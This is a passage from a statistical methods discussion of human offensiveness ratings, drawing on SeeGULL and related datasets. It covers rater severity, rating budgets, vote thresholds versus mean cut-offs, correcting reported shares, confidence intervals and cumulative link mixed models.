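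Using more raters reduces this error, even without collecting more ratings. If 30 raters share the 1,000 words equally, with three random raters per word, the total is still 3,000 ratings. The standard error of the language's average falls to 0.09, and 95% of chance differences between two such languages would be smaller than 0.26 points. D3CODE has at least 516 raters in every region, so if their severity varies as much, that variation would add only about 0.02 points to the standard error of a region's average.

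In the multilingual SeeGULL, 22.6% of the Italian stereotypes have a mean score of at least 2, compared with 1.8% of the Hindi ones. A severe panel raises this percentage as well as the average, so the difference between the languages may be partly due to differences in how severely their panels rate.

The fewer people who rated each language, the more seriously we should take this possibility. Bhutani and colleagues don't give the number of raters per language in their paper, but refer readers to a separate data card for details of data collection. Their description would fit either three Italians rating everything or 60 sharing the work, and the variance in the Italian average due to rater severity would be 20 times as large with three.

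The other results are inconclusive. Five groups of raters in India worked on five languages, and their percentages range from 1.8% for Hindi to 6.1% for Bengali. The figure for Bengali in Bangladesh is 2.8%. The figures for Spanish are 13.3% in Spain and 8.1% in Mexico. These differences could come from culture, how severely the panels rated, or the words they rated, since the sets of stereotypes overlap only partly.

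The English SeeGULL avoids this problem because Jha and colleagues recruited raters for all its attributes in one place. A strict group would raise the scores of words linked with Pakistan and with Japan alike. Statistical models can also adjust for severity when different panels have raters or items in common.

### Spending a fixed budget

Researchers with a fixed number of ratings can spread them over many items or concentrate them on a few, depending on what they want to estimate. The table divides 3,000 ratings three ways, again with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a single-rater reliability of 0.30. It assumes that randomly chosen raters judge each item, so differences in their severity average out.

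| Division of 3,000 ratings | Standard error of the overall average | Standard error of one item's score |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 items, 1 rating each | 0.027 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 items, 3 ratings each | 0.035 | 0.72 |
| 300 items, 10 ratings each | 0.053 | 0.40 |

For estimating the overall average, it is best to collect one rating per item. Every row has the same total number of ratings, so the raters contribute the same amount of error, but having more items gives a better sample of the language. For the score of one item, only the number of ratings on that item matters.

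Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested the choice on machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese ones, and three of them checked each translated document. Riley and colleagues then drew many smaller studies from these ratings and counted how often a repeat study put systems in the same order wherever the original had found a significant difference.

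Rating a given number of documents once each produced more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Giving one rater every system's translation of the same document also helped. For English–German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations freely. A harsh rater then marks down all the systems equally, so the harshness cancels out of the comparison.

These results are about ranking systems by their averages. Riley and colleagues don't claim that single ratings measure the absolute quality of one system, and they caution that their expert raters may be less noisy than others. Their design doesn't justify trusting one person's rating of one document.

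Studies that compare models with the spread of human opinion on each item often favour more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulates human ratings and two AI models, one whose answers follow the same distribution as the human ratings and one whose answers are slightly distorted. It then uses the p-value to measure how clearly a test can tell the models apart. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good.

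When the test measured the distance between a model's average answer and the human average on each item, more ratings per item gave lower p-values for the same total number of ratings. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 ratings per item to reach significance. When the test only counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, more items worked better. Small errors in the averages often don't change which model is closer on an item, so reducing them gains little.

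Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulation to unordered categories, with totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings. They conclude that collecting more ratings per item is often better than rating more items, and that a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough, usually with more than ten per item. This holds best for measures that compare the full distribution of answers. On one such measure, the smallest successful total for DICES was 500 ratings, and 80 ratings per item gave the best result.

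That leaves only about six conversations. So few can be enough in the simulation because it distorts the worse model's answers to the same degree on every item. A real chatbot might fail only on questions about medicine, for example, and six conversations could easily miss that subject. In these simulations, more ratings per item also means more answers from each model. A project that paid only for extra human ratings wouldn't get that advantage.

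Pandita and colleagues found that one or two ratings per item usually worked best for plain accuracy, which compares majority verdicts. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings in total, the better model scored higher 86% of the time when 2,500 comments got one rating each, but only 23% of the time when ten comments got 250 each.

Majority votes can hide a worse model's errors. Suppose 70% of people call a conversation safe, and a model follows their distribution but replaces 30% of its answers with coin flips. It will answer "safe" 64% of the time. With enough answers, its majority verdict will match the human one, so the accuracy score won't show the flaw.

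Both sets of simulations treat each item as if new people had rated it. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They sampled the real DICES ratings in two ways, either keeping each rater's answers together across conversations or choosing raters separately for each conversation.

For accuracy with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.045 when the test tracked the raters' identities and 0.019 when it ignored them. Both are below the usual limit of 0.05, but ignoring identities made the evidence look much stronger than it was. With a smaller difference between the models, the test that ignored identities reached significance at 25,000 ratings, while the test that tracked them didn't reach it at any total up to 50,000.

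The follow-up also examined a collection of social-media comments split into batches of 20, each rated by a separate group of people. Accounting for the batches raised the total number of ratings needed for a significant result on accuracy from 500 to 2,500. A multilingual dataset with a separate panel for each language has a similar structure on a larger scale, so a calculation that ignores who rated what is likely to overstate the evidence there too.

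SeeGULL's scores serve both to compare countries and to describe single words, and the two uses call for dividing the ratings differently. Jha and colleagues collected 5,400 ratings, three for each of 1,800 attributes. With ten raters per attribute, the same number of ratings would have covered only 540 attributes. Assuming a single-rater reliability of 0.30, that would have raised the reliability of each word's score from 0.56 to 0.81, but left the other 1,260 attributes without a score.

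## Reporting the percentage of items above a cut-off

Many people who use offensiveness data only need to know how many items are offensive enough to act on. Researchers answer this by choosing a cut-off for the mean score and reporting the percentage of items that reach it. Bhutani and colleagues do this for every language in the multilingual SeeGULL, using a cut-off of 2, the numeric code for "somewhat offensive".

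| Language (country of raters) | Stereotypes with a mean of 2 or more | All stereotypes | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian (Italy) | 223 | 986 | 22.62% |
| Swahili (Kenya) | 213 | 965 | 22.07% |
| Spanish (Spain) | 179 | 1,344 | 13.32% |
| Thai (Thailand) | 116 | 964 | 12.03% |
| Arabic (UAE) | 86 | 943 | 10.78% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 180 | 2,082 | 8.65% |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 142 | 1,745 | 8.14% |
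| Japanese (Japan) | 71 | 882 | 8.05% |
| Indonesian (Indonesia) | 91 | 1,141 | 7.98% |
| German (Germany) | 72 | 1,037 | 6.94% |
| Malay (Malaysia) | 88 | 1,288 | 6.83% |
| Bengali (India) | 57 | 929 | 6.14% |
| Vietnamese (Vietnam) | 47 | 782 | 6.01% |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 91 | 1,520 | 5.99% |
| French (France) | 60 | 1,238 | 4.85% |
| Turkish (Turkey) | 40 | 1,021 | 3.92% |
| Telugu (India) | 10 | 272 | 3.68% |
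| Dutch (Netherlands) | 45 | 1,233 | 3.65% |
| Marathi (India) | 38 | 1,197 | 3.17% |
| Tamil (India) | 43 | 1,389 | 3.10% |
| Bengali (Bangladesh) | 36 | 1,276 | 2.82% |
| Korean (South Korea) | 23 | 864 | 2.66% |
| Hindi (India) | 14 | 763 | 1.83% |

In total, 1,965 stereotypes reach the cut-off, about 7.6% of the dataset. The Italian share is twelve times the Hindi one.

Only the Arabic row has inconsistent figures. The reported share is 10.78%, but 86 out of 943 is 9.12%. A share of 10.78% would be correct for about 798 stereotypes. Perhaps the other 145 have no offensiveness score, but Bhutani and colleagues don't explain the difference. If those 145 do lack scores, the share for all 943 could be anywhere from 9.1%, if none of them would have reached the cut-off, to 24.5%, if all of them would have. At 24.5%, Arabic would rank first instead of fifth.

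### What a mean score of 2 requires

Bhutani and colleagues describe the stereotypes above the cut-off as "marked as 'Somewhat Offensive' or more". The cut-off applies to the average of three codes, which can reach 2 without all three raters choosing "somewhat offensive" or a worse label. Most readers would take the description to mean that all three did.

Of the 56 possible rating profiles, 22 have a mean of at least 2. In 10 of them, all three raters chose "somewhat offensive" or worse. In the other 12, at least one rater chose a milder label or was unsure. The profile (1, 1, 4) passes even though two raters found the word only slightly offensive, while (−1, 3, 3) fails with a mean of 1.67 even though two raters found the word moderately offensive.

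The result for (−1, 3, 3) also depends on the codes. If the five labels were numbered 1 to 5, "somewhat offensive" would be 3, and the same answers would become (1, 4, 4), with a mean of exactly 3, so the word would pass. A word with the profile (−1, 2, 4), which also fails under SeeGULL's codes, would pass too. A researcher could therefore change the reported percentage by renumbering the labels.

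A vote threshold avoids this problem. It counts an item only if at least a set number of raters choose a given label or a worse one. With three raters, a natural choice is to require two votes for "somewhat offensive" or worse. This is the same as requiring a median rating of at least "somewhat offensive", so it depends only on the order of the labels.

Under this rule, 28 profiles pass, and 21 of them also have a mean of at least 2. The only profile that passes on its mean but fails on votes is (1, 1, 4). Seven profiles pass on votes but fail on their means:

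- (−1, 2, 2), (−1, 2, 3), (−1, 2, 4) and (−1, 3, 3), in which the third rater saw no offence
- (0, 2, 2) and (0, 2, 3), in which the third rater was unsure
- (1, 2, 2), in which the third rater chose "slightly offensive"

The choice of rule can matter in practice, as in the examples that Jha and colleagues print for the English SeeGULL. In that table, 20 rows have a mean of at least 2, while 25 have at least two ratings of "somewhat offensive" or worse. Requiring only one such rating would raise the number to 35, and requiring three would lower it to 10. These examples are only illustrations, and a few attributes appear twice, so the full dataset could give different proportions. But a two-vote rule would probably give higher percentages than the mean cut-off there too, because it excludes only one of the profiles that meet the mean cut-off.

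Counting votes makes the percentage easier to describe, but a two-vote rule, like the median, can hide one rater's strong objection. Someone who wants to protect the most upset reader may reasonably prefer the mean, or a rule that counts an item as offensive if even one rater votes "extremely offensive".

### Rare items and false alarms

Suppose that 5% of a dataset's items are truly offensive, meaning that most eligible raters would call them at least "somewhat offensive". Each rater flags a truly offensive item 70% of the time and any other item 10% of the time. Even careful raters can produce these rates, because people disagree about what is offensive. If 70% of people object to a word, a randomly chosen rater has a 30% chance of not objecting to it.

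If the three raters answer independently, at least one of them flags a truly offensive item with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. At least one flags any other item with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. With two votes required, the probabilities are 78.4% and 2.8%, and with three they are 34.3% and 0.1%. In a dataset of 1,000 items, 50 are truly offensive and 950 are not:

| Votes required | Truly offensive items flagged | Other items flagged | Reported share |
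|---|---|---|---|
| One | 49 | 257 | 30.6% |
| Two | 39 | 27 | 6.6% |
| Three | 17 | 1 | 1.8% |

The true share is 5% in every row, but the reported share ranges from 1.8% to 30.6%. Requiring two votes gives the closest result, partly because the 11 offensive items the panels miss offset some of the 27 items they wrongly flag. About four in ten of the flagged items aren't offensive.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse the same problem for language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Write *θ* for the true share, *h* for the hit rate (the chance of flagging an item that belongs in the category) and *f* for the false-alarm rate (the chance of flagging an item that doesn't). The expected reported share is

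*θh* + (1 − *θ*)*f*.

Lee and colleagues show that the reported share is too high when the true share, *θ*, is below *f*/(*f* + 1 − *h*), and too low when *θ* is above it. With two votes required in the example, this turning point is 11.5%, so the panels would overstate a true share of 5% and understate a true share of 20%, which they would report as 17.9%. With one vote required, the turning point is 91%, so the panels would overstate almost any realistic share.

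False alarms distort the reported percentage most when the category is very rare. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across eight languages, based on 540,000 tweets each labelled by three native speakers. If the panels in the example had labelled those tweets under a two-vote rule, they would have reported 3.0%, about ten times that share.

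Even when overall agreement is high, the way researchers resolve disagreements can greatly affect the result. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier paper from the same project, reports that all three raters agreed on 93.4% of tweets. Agreement was easy on most tweets because they were plainly harmless. The raters disagreed on the other 6.6%, which is more than twenty times the share of tweets that were hateful.

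*HateDay* used a simple majority vote. For the later study, the first author also checked every tweet that had at least one "hate" label and corrected any mistakes. In the 1,000-item example, this would mean checking 306 items. If the author judged them all correctly, the reported share would fall from 30.6% to 4.9%, leaving out only the offensive items that all three raters overlooked. This is an efficient way to find rare items, but it gives one person the final say. That is easier to defend when a written policy defines the category than when the question is how offended people feel.

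*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) measured how the vote threshold affects the results. Three online workers marked the hopes and concerns about AI in each paragraph of a set of news articles, and the researchers checked the paragraphs marked as raising concerns about military uses. When one vote was enough to count a paragraph, 80% of the counted paragraphs did raise the concern. When two votes were required, all of them did, but only 59% of the relevant paragraphs were counted. For every 80 relevant paragraphs, the total would therefore be 100 under a one-vote rule and 47 under a two-vote rule.

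The researchers report that the one-vote rule found 100% of the relevant paragraphs, but the figure could not have been lower because they checked only paragraphs that at least one worker had marked. They would not have found a relevant paragraph that all three workers had missed. They chose the one-vote rule because many of the hopes and concerns appeared only rarely in the articles.

### Why random error inflates a high cut-off

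A cut-off on the mean score can exaggerate how common a rare category is, even if raters are just as likely to rate too low as too high. Suppose the items' true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is two standard deviations above the average, so about 2.3% of the items are truly above it. Each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5, which makes single-rater reliability about 0.31.

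The mean of *n* ratings then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 2.25/*n*) across items. With three raters this is 1.32, so the scores are more spread out than the true values, and more of them fall above the cut-off:

| Raters per item | Items above the cut-off |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% |
| 3 | 6.5% |
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 24 | 2.8% |
| No rating error | 2.3% |

Rating errors push some items above the cut-off and others below it. When the cut-off is high, many more items are just below it than above it, so more move up than down. Among 1,000 items, about 23 truly belong above the cut-off. Panels of three raters would put 65 there, of which only about 15 would belong.

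This makes it risky to compare datasets with different panel sizes. If one team used three raters and another used ten for the same words, the first team would report nearly twice the share of offensive items. Their average scores for the whole language would differ only by chance, because positive and negative errors cancel out in an average.

Whether random error raises or lowers the reported percentage depends on where the cut-off lies. If the cut-off is at the average of the true scores, random error would leave the percentage at 50%. If it is two standard deviations below the average, panels of three would report 93.5% of items above it, when the true figure is 97.7%.

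Real offensiveness scores don't follow a bell curve. If nobody objects to a word, every panel gives it the lowest score, with no error. SeeGULL has many such words, so the effect may be smaller there than in the example. Error should still raise the share of words scoring 2 or more in languages where few words have a true score that high and many have one just below it.

### Correcting the reported share

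If researchers know the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, they can work backwards from the reported share to the true one. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If *p* is the reported share, the corrected share is

(*p* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*).

In the example with two votes required, this is (6.58 − 2.8)/(78.4 − 2.8), which gives back the true share of 5%.

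Researchers have to estimate the two rates from a calibration set, a sample of items with more trustworthy labels. An offensiveness project could have a much larger panel rate a few hundred of its words and treat that panel's majority vote as the correct answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) takes a similar approach to false information. Senior fact-checkers reviewed a sample of the junior fact-checkers' labels in each language, and the researchers used the errors the seniors found to correct the labels that only juniors had assigned.

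A small calibration set leaves the corrected share very uncertain. Lee and colleagues consider a judge with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30% that reports a share of 30%. Even with unlimited items to judge, it would take about 200 calibration items to get a 95% confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. Offensive words are rare, so a random calibration sample might contain too few of them to estimate the hit rate well. Lee and colleagues propose checking a small pilot sample first, then deciding how many items of each kind to add.

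The correction can also produce a negative share, which is impossible, if the reported share is lower than the false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which corrected an automatic classifier with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, set negative results to zero. With the example's false-alarm rate of 2.8%, the Hindi share of 1.83% would also become zero. This would more likely mean that 2.8% is too high for the Hindi panels than that the Hindi data contain no offensive stereotypes.

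*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration set to compare AI models if the judge makes different errors on each. Raters' errors can also differ between languages, so each language needs its own calibration set. Suppose that 5% of the items in a second language are truly offensive, as in the first, but its raters are stricter, each flagging 80% of offensive items and 20% of the others. Under the two-vote rule, they would report 14.4%. Correcting this with the first panel's error rates would give 15.3%, widening the gap between the languages from 7.8 to 10.3 percentage points even though the true share is the same in both.

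### Gaps between groups depend on the threshold

Bhutani and colleagues also had people in two countries judge the same candidate stereotypes in Spanish, Portuguese and Bengali. The raters voted on whether a stereotype exists in society, not how offensive it is, but their votes show the effect of changing the vote threshold.

| Votes required | Spain | Mexico | Portugal | Brazil | India | Bangladesh |
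|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 65.8% | 89.6% | 79.7% | 98.0% | 67.5% | 97.5% |
| Two | 31.0% | 35.2% | 45.4% | 74.5% | 35.6% | 87.5% |
| Three | 11.6% | 9.6% | 21.9% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 44.3% |

When one vote is enough to count a pair as recognised, the percentage of the 1,229 Spanish pairs recognised is 23.8 percentage points higher among Mexican raters than among raters in Spain. The gap shrinks to 4.2 points when two votes are required, and when three are required, the percentage is 2.0 points higher in Spain.

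That reversal may be due to chance. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for Spain's lead runs from −0.4 to 4.4 points, which includes zero. Comparing the panels pair by pair could be more precise, because they judged the same pairs, but it would require the individual votes. The narrowing from 23.8 points to almost nothing is much too large to be due to chance.

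The pattern comes from pairs that only one rater recognised, which make up 54% of the Mexican results and 35% of the Spanish ones. The results would look much like this if one rater on each Mexican panel accepted most of the pairs and the other two were more selective. The gap at a cut-off of one vote could therefore reflect a few raters' habits more than a difference between Mexico and Spain.

For the other two languages, the same country leads at every threshold, but the size of the gap varies. Brazil's lead over Portugal is 18.3 points at a threshold of one vote, 29.1 at two and 5.8 at three. Bangladesh leads India by at least 30 points at every threshold, so its lead doesn't depend on which one is chosen, although it could still depend on who the raters were.

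### The same problem in school statistics

Education researchers know this problem from the percentage of pupils who score "proficient" on a test. In the United States, the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made this percentage the main measure of a school's success, and each state chose its own passing score. Ho (2008), in *The problem with "proficiency"*, argued that the percentage misrepresents progress over time, gaps between groups and changes in those gaps.

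An invented example shows how the distortion arises. Two groups of pupils take a test, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. One group averages 50 and the other 55. A year later, every pupil scores 5 points higher, so the gap between the averages is still 5 points. The gap in the percentage of proficient pupils changes anyway:

| | Gap with a passing score of 47.5 | Gap with a passing score of 62.5 |
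|---|---|---|
| First year | 17.5 percentage points | 12.1 percentage points |
| Second year | 12.1 percentage points | 17.5 percentage points |

For the same pupils, a state with the low passing score would report that the gap was closing, while a state with the high one would report that it was growing.

The percentage changes most when many pupils are close to the passing score. The weaker group has more pupils just below the low passing score, so it gains more from the improvement when that score is used, while the stronger group gains more with the high one for the same reason. A school can also raise its percentage by concentrating on pupils just below the passing score, even if nobody else learns anything.

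Suppose a developer makes a chatbot's answers in two languages less offensive by the same amount. The percentage of answers above a fixed cut-off will usually fall more in the language that had more answers just above the cut-off. The developer might conclude that the safety work had failed in the other language.

Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, propose comparing groups using all the categories instead of a single cut-off. Their method starts from the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. If we draw one pair at random from Spain's results and one from Mexico's, the Mexican pair has more votes 45% of the time, the Spanish pair has more 27% of the time, and the rest are ties. Mexico is moderately ahead overall, which none of the three thresholds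 shows alone.

### Confidence intervals for shares

Some of the percentages for the multilingual SeeGULL rest on very few offensive items. The Telugu figure of 3.68% comes from 10 stereotypes out of 272, and the Hindi figure of 1.83% comes from 14 out of 763. The counts are exact for the dataset, but the percentages only estimate the share to expect among other stereotypes collected in the same way. A confidence interval shows how far off those estimates could be.

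The usual confidence interval for a percentage is the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors. This formula works badly for small counts. Tonneau and colleagues found six violent hateful tweets in their random Arabic sample, and Twitter had removed none of them five months later. The formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, even though six tweets are too few to show that Twitter never removed such content.

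Tonneau and colleagues used an interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, which contains every true share reasonably compatible with the observed count. When none of six items is above the cut-off, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 39%. For the Telugu stereotypes, it runs from 2.0% to 6.6%, and for the Hindi ones from 1.1% to 3.1%. The Telugu and Hindi intervals overlap, and a direct comparison shows no clear difference between the languages.

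Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume the stereotypes are independent. Stereotypes with the same attribute share its score, so they reach or miss the cut-off together. Suppose seven of the ten offensive Telugu stereotypes used one attribute with the profile (2, 2, 2). If one rater had chosen "slightly offensive" instead, all seven would have fallen below the cut-off, and the Telugu share would have dropped from 3.7% to 1.1%.

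A rough adjustment is to divide the number of stereotypes by 3.6, the average number per attribute in the whole dataset:

| Language | Reported share | Interval if stereotypes were independent | Interval adjusted for shared attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.6% | 20.1% to 25.3% | 18.1% to 27.9% |
| Telugu | 3.7% | 2.0% to 6.6% | 1.2% to 10.6% |
| Hindi | 1.8% | 1.1% to 3.1% | 0.7% to 4.7% |

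The adjustment assumes that every attribute belongs to about the same number of stereotypes. If a few attributes are much more common than the rest, the intervals should be even wider.

With the full data, a researcher can do better with a cluster bootstrap. The researcher draws attributes at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many attributes as the original, and includes all the stereotypes for each attribute drawn. The researcher then calculates the share above the cut-off, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this with 82 scientific papers, keeping all the comparisons from one paper together. In each of 10,000 rounds, it also drew new values for the classifier's hit rate and false-alarm rate, so the interval included the uncertainty about both.

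The gap between Italian and Hindi is far too wide to be explained by chance in which attributes entered the dataset. But none of these intervals accounts for how severe the raters were. A bootstrap could do so by resampling raters as well, if the data show which rater gave each answer and each language had more than a handful of raters.

### Choosing a threshold

Despite these problems, people who make decisions need a cut-off. A filter has to block a sentence or let it through, and a developer with time to review 200 stereotypes has to decide which 200. Percentages are also useful because a language with a low average score might still contain hundreds of extremely offensive stereotypes, which a safety team needs to know about.

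The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, the chance that an item is truly offensive rises steeply with the number of votes:

| Votes for "offensive" | Truly offensive items | Other items | Chance that an item is truly offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 693 | 0.2% |
| One | 9 | 231 | 3.9% |
| Two | 22 | 26 | 46% |
| Three | 17 | 1 | 95% |

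If a developer already blocks items with three votes, also blocking those with two would catch 22 more offensive items and block 26 harmless ones. That is worthwhile if missing an offensive item is at least 1.2 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Blocking items with one vote as well would catch only 9 more offensive items and block another 231 harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 24 times as bad.

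These ratios change with the share of offensive items. If 20% of the items were truly offensive instead of 5%, blocking items with a single vote would make sense once a miss was about five times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold that works for comments users have reported may therefore block far too much when a developer applies it to everything people write.

*If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (2024) recommends different thresholds for different uses. Three people judged whether passages of text needed a warning about distressing content. All three said no for 55% of the passages and yes for 9%, so the share counted as needing a warning is 45% if one vote is required and 9% if three are. The paper describes one vote as suitable for assigning warnings, where the aim is to miss as little as possible. For moderation tools, it recommends two or three votes, because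 wrongly removing someone's text is more serious than adding an unnecessary warning.

Jha and colleagues released each rater's answers instead of settling disagreements by majority vote, so that users could set a threshold for their own purpose. The English SeeGULL contains 7,750 stereotypes about nationalities if only one rater has to recognize a stereotype, and 1,171 if all three must recognize it. Users can also count the votes for each offensiveness label instead of relying on the mean.

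Bhutani and colleagues likewise leave the filtering to users. They say their release gives the number of raters who recognised each stereotype and its mean offensiveness rating. With only the mean, users can change the score cut-off but can't reliably apply a vote threshold, because they usually can't work out the individual ratings from the mean.

Researchers can also choose a threshold after seeing the results. Mexicans recognise more stereotypes than Spaniards at a one-vote threshold but fewer at a three-vote threshold, so a researcher could report whichever result they preferred. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the threshold before they look at the data, or by reporting the results for every threshold.

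In one of their main comparisons, Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter was much more likely to remove scams than hateful tweets, but their raters often disagreed about what counted as a scam. They therefore repeated the analysis at all three cut-offs, requiring one, two and then three votes to count a tweet as a scam. Scams were far more likely to be removed than ordinary tweets at every cut-off.

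## Models that keep the categories and the individual raters

A severe panel raises both a word's mean score and its number of "offensive" votes. A cumulative link mixed model estimates each rater's severity separately from the word's offensiveness. It also estimates the boundaries between labels from the ratings, so researchers don't have to choose numeric codes for them.

### How the model explains a rating

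Like other ordinal models, this one assumes that boundaries, *τ*, divide the possible strengths of a rater's reaction into labels. The strength is the word's offensiveness, *θ*, plus the rater's severity, *s*, plus a random part. The probability that rater *j* gives item *i* label *k* or a milder one is

*F*(*τₖ* − *θᵢ* − *sⱼ*),

where *F* is usually the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The probability of one particular label is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula.

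Suppose that the four boundaries between SeeGULL's five labels lie at 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and that a word has an offensiveness of 0.5. An average rater has a severity of 0, and a severe one has a severity of 1:

| Label | Average rater | Severe rater |
|---|---|---|
| Not offensive | 31% | 7% |
| Slightly offensive | 19% | 9% |
| Somewhat offensive | 19% | 15% |
| Moderately offensive | 24% | 38% |
| Extremely offensive | 7% | 31% |

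The severe rater's column is the same as an average rater's would be for a word with an offensiveness of 1.5. The ratings of one word aren't enough to tell these two situations apart.

Syiem and Velloso give a simple example of how to find the boundaries from ratings. If 10% of ratings have the lowest label, the first boundary is 1.28 standard deviations below the average reaction, because 10% of a bell curve lies below that point. If another 15% have the next label, the second boundary is 0.67 standard deviations below the average. In practice, the software estimates the boundaries, items and raters together.

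### Telling a harsh panel from an offensive word

To separate severity from offensiveness, the model needs raters who have judged some of the same words. Suppose that two large groups of raters both judge a set of equally offensive words, and that everyone within a group is equally severe. Group A alone then judges word X, and group B alone judges word Y. The table gives the share of ratings that are "somewhat offensive" or worse:

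| Words | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 31% | 69% |
| Word X | 50% | 84% (predicted) |
| Word Y | 31% (predicted) | 69% |

X is more offensive than Y, even though the observed share of raters who objected was 50% for X and 69% for Y. On the shared words, group A's average reaction is 0.5 below the boundary for "somewhat offensive" and group B's is 0.5 above it, so group B is more severe by 1. If we subtract 1 from group B's reaction to Y, we find that only 31% of group A would have objected to it.

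Each word in SeeGULL has only three ratings, but if a rater judges 200 words, a model can estimate that person's severity from 200 ratings. This requires knowing which ratings came from the same person, and a profile such as (2, 1, −1) doesn't show whether the person who gave the 2 also rated the next word.

If Italian and Hindi have no raters or items in common in the multilingual SeeGULL, the ratings can't show whether the gap between the two languages comes from the words or the raters. Adding 1 to the offensiveness of every Italian word and subtracting 1 from the severity of every Italian rater leaves all the model's predicted ratings unchanged. If three people rated 1,000 Italian words and three others rated 1,000 Hindi words, a model with no term for language would attribute nearly all of the gap to the raters, because it assumes that three unusual raters are far more likely than a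 thousand unusual words. With a language term, the model would attribute the gap to the language instead, with a wide margin of error.

Bhutani and colleagues' raters all read English, so every panel could have rated the same few dozen English words to link the panels' ratings. This would work only if those words were equally offensive everywhere. If Italians really are more hurt by being called lazy than Indians are, the model's estimates of rater severity would wrongly include that difference.

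The same issue arises when people rate AI models at different times. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) fitted a cumulative link mixed model to 82,256 ratings of how harmful AI responses were, with separate effects for each prompt and each rater. In the second of two phases, 12 people gave an average of 12 ratings per response, so nearly all of them must have rated each response, and their severity hardly affects comparisons between that phase's four AI models. Comparisons with the older AI models from the first phase, which had 17 raters, are less reliable. If the second group was made up of different, harsher raters, the newer AI models would look more harmful. Reusing the same prompts doesn't prevent this, because the two groups judged different responses.

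### Why three ratings pull estimates towards the average

The model is called "mixed" because it assumes that items and raters each come from a population with a certain spread. This assumption helps most when an item has few ratings. If all three raters call a word "not offensive", their ratings alone set no lower limit on its offensiveness, since an even milder word would make those answers even more likely. The model rules out extreme values because they would be rare among the other words.

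Suppose words' offensiveness has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the boundaries are those in the first example, and all raters have average severity. After three "not offensive" ratings, a word's most likely value is 0.94 below the average, and after 24 it is 1.84 below. The model pulls estimates towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage, and the pull weakens as ratings accumulate. Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate overall, but it understates how unusual the few truly extreme words are.

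The model also gives different estimates for the profiles (−1, 2, 4) and (1, 1, 3), which have the same mean in SeeGULL. With these invented boundaries, the word with the first profile gets 0.65 and the word with the second gets 0.48. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.5, so the model provides almost no evidence about which word is more offensive. Its estimates are more useful than a bare mean here mainly because they include a standard error.

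### Estimating the share above a cut-off

In the earlier example of a high cut-off, rating errors led panels of three to put 6.5% of items above it instead of 2.3%. A fitted model separates variation among items from variation due to raters, so it can estimate the share above the cut-off from the items' own distribution.

Counting the model's estimates for individual items would not work, because shrinkage makes those estimates less spread out than the true values:

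| Method, with three ratings per item | Share above the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Count the mean scores | 6.5% |
| Count the shrunken estimates | 0.4% |
| Use the fitted distribution of items | 2.3% |

The last figure is exactly right because the example's items follow a bell curve, as the model assumes. SeeGULL has many words that nobody finds offensive, so a single bell curve could misjudge how many words lie at the offensive end. A researcher can check this by generating artificial profiles from the fitted model. If the model produces far fewer unanimous "extremely offensive" panels than the real data contain, its estimate for the top of the scale is probably too low.

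With Bayesian software, the researcher can also draw thousands of plausible sets of values for all the items and calculate the share of items above the boundary in each set. The middle 95% of those shares gives an interval that accounts for uncertainty about the items, raters and boundaries.

### A test on pairs of letters

Psychologists often publish average ratings of words or pictures for other researchers to use. In *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) tested whether the model would give better values than averages. They simulated 100 items with 25 ratings each and converted the same underlying reactions into labels in five ways, for example with equal steps or with wide regions for the two end labels. Averages gave accurate distances between items only when the steps were equal. The model's estimates were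 close to the true values in all five cases.

Adding rater severity to the model made the item estimates more accurate when raters varied more than items, and didn't make them less accurate when raters varied less. The estimates were also better than ordinary means when the simulated reactions or items didn't follow a bell curve.

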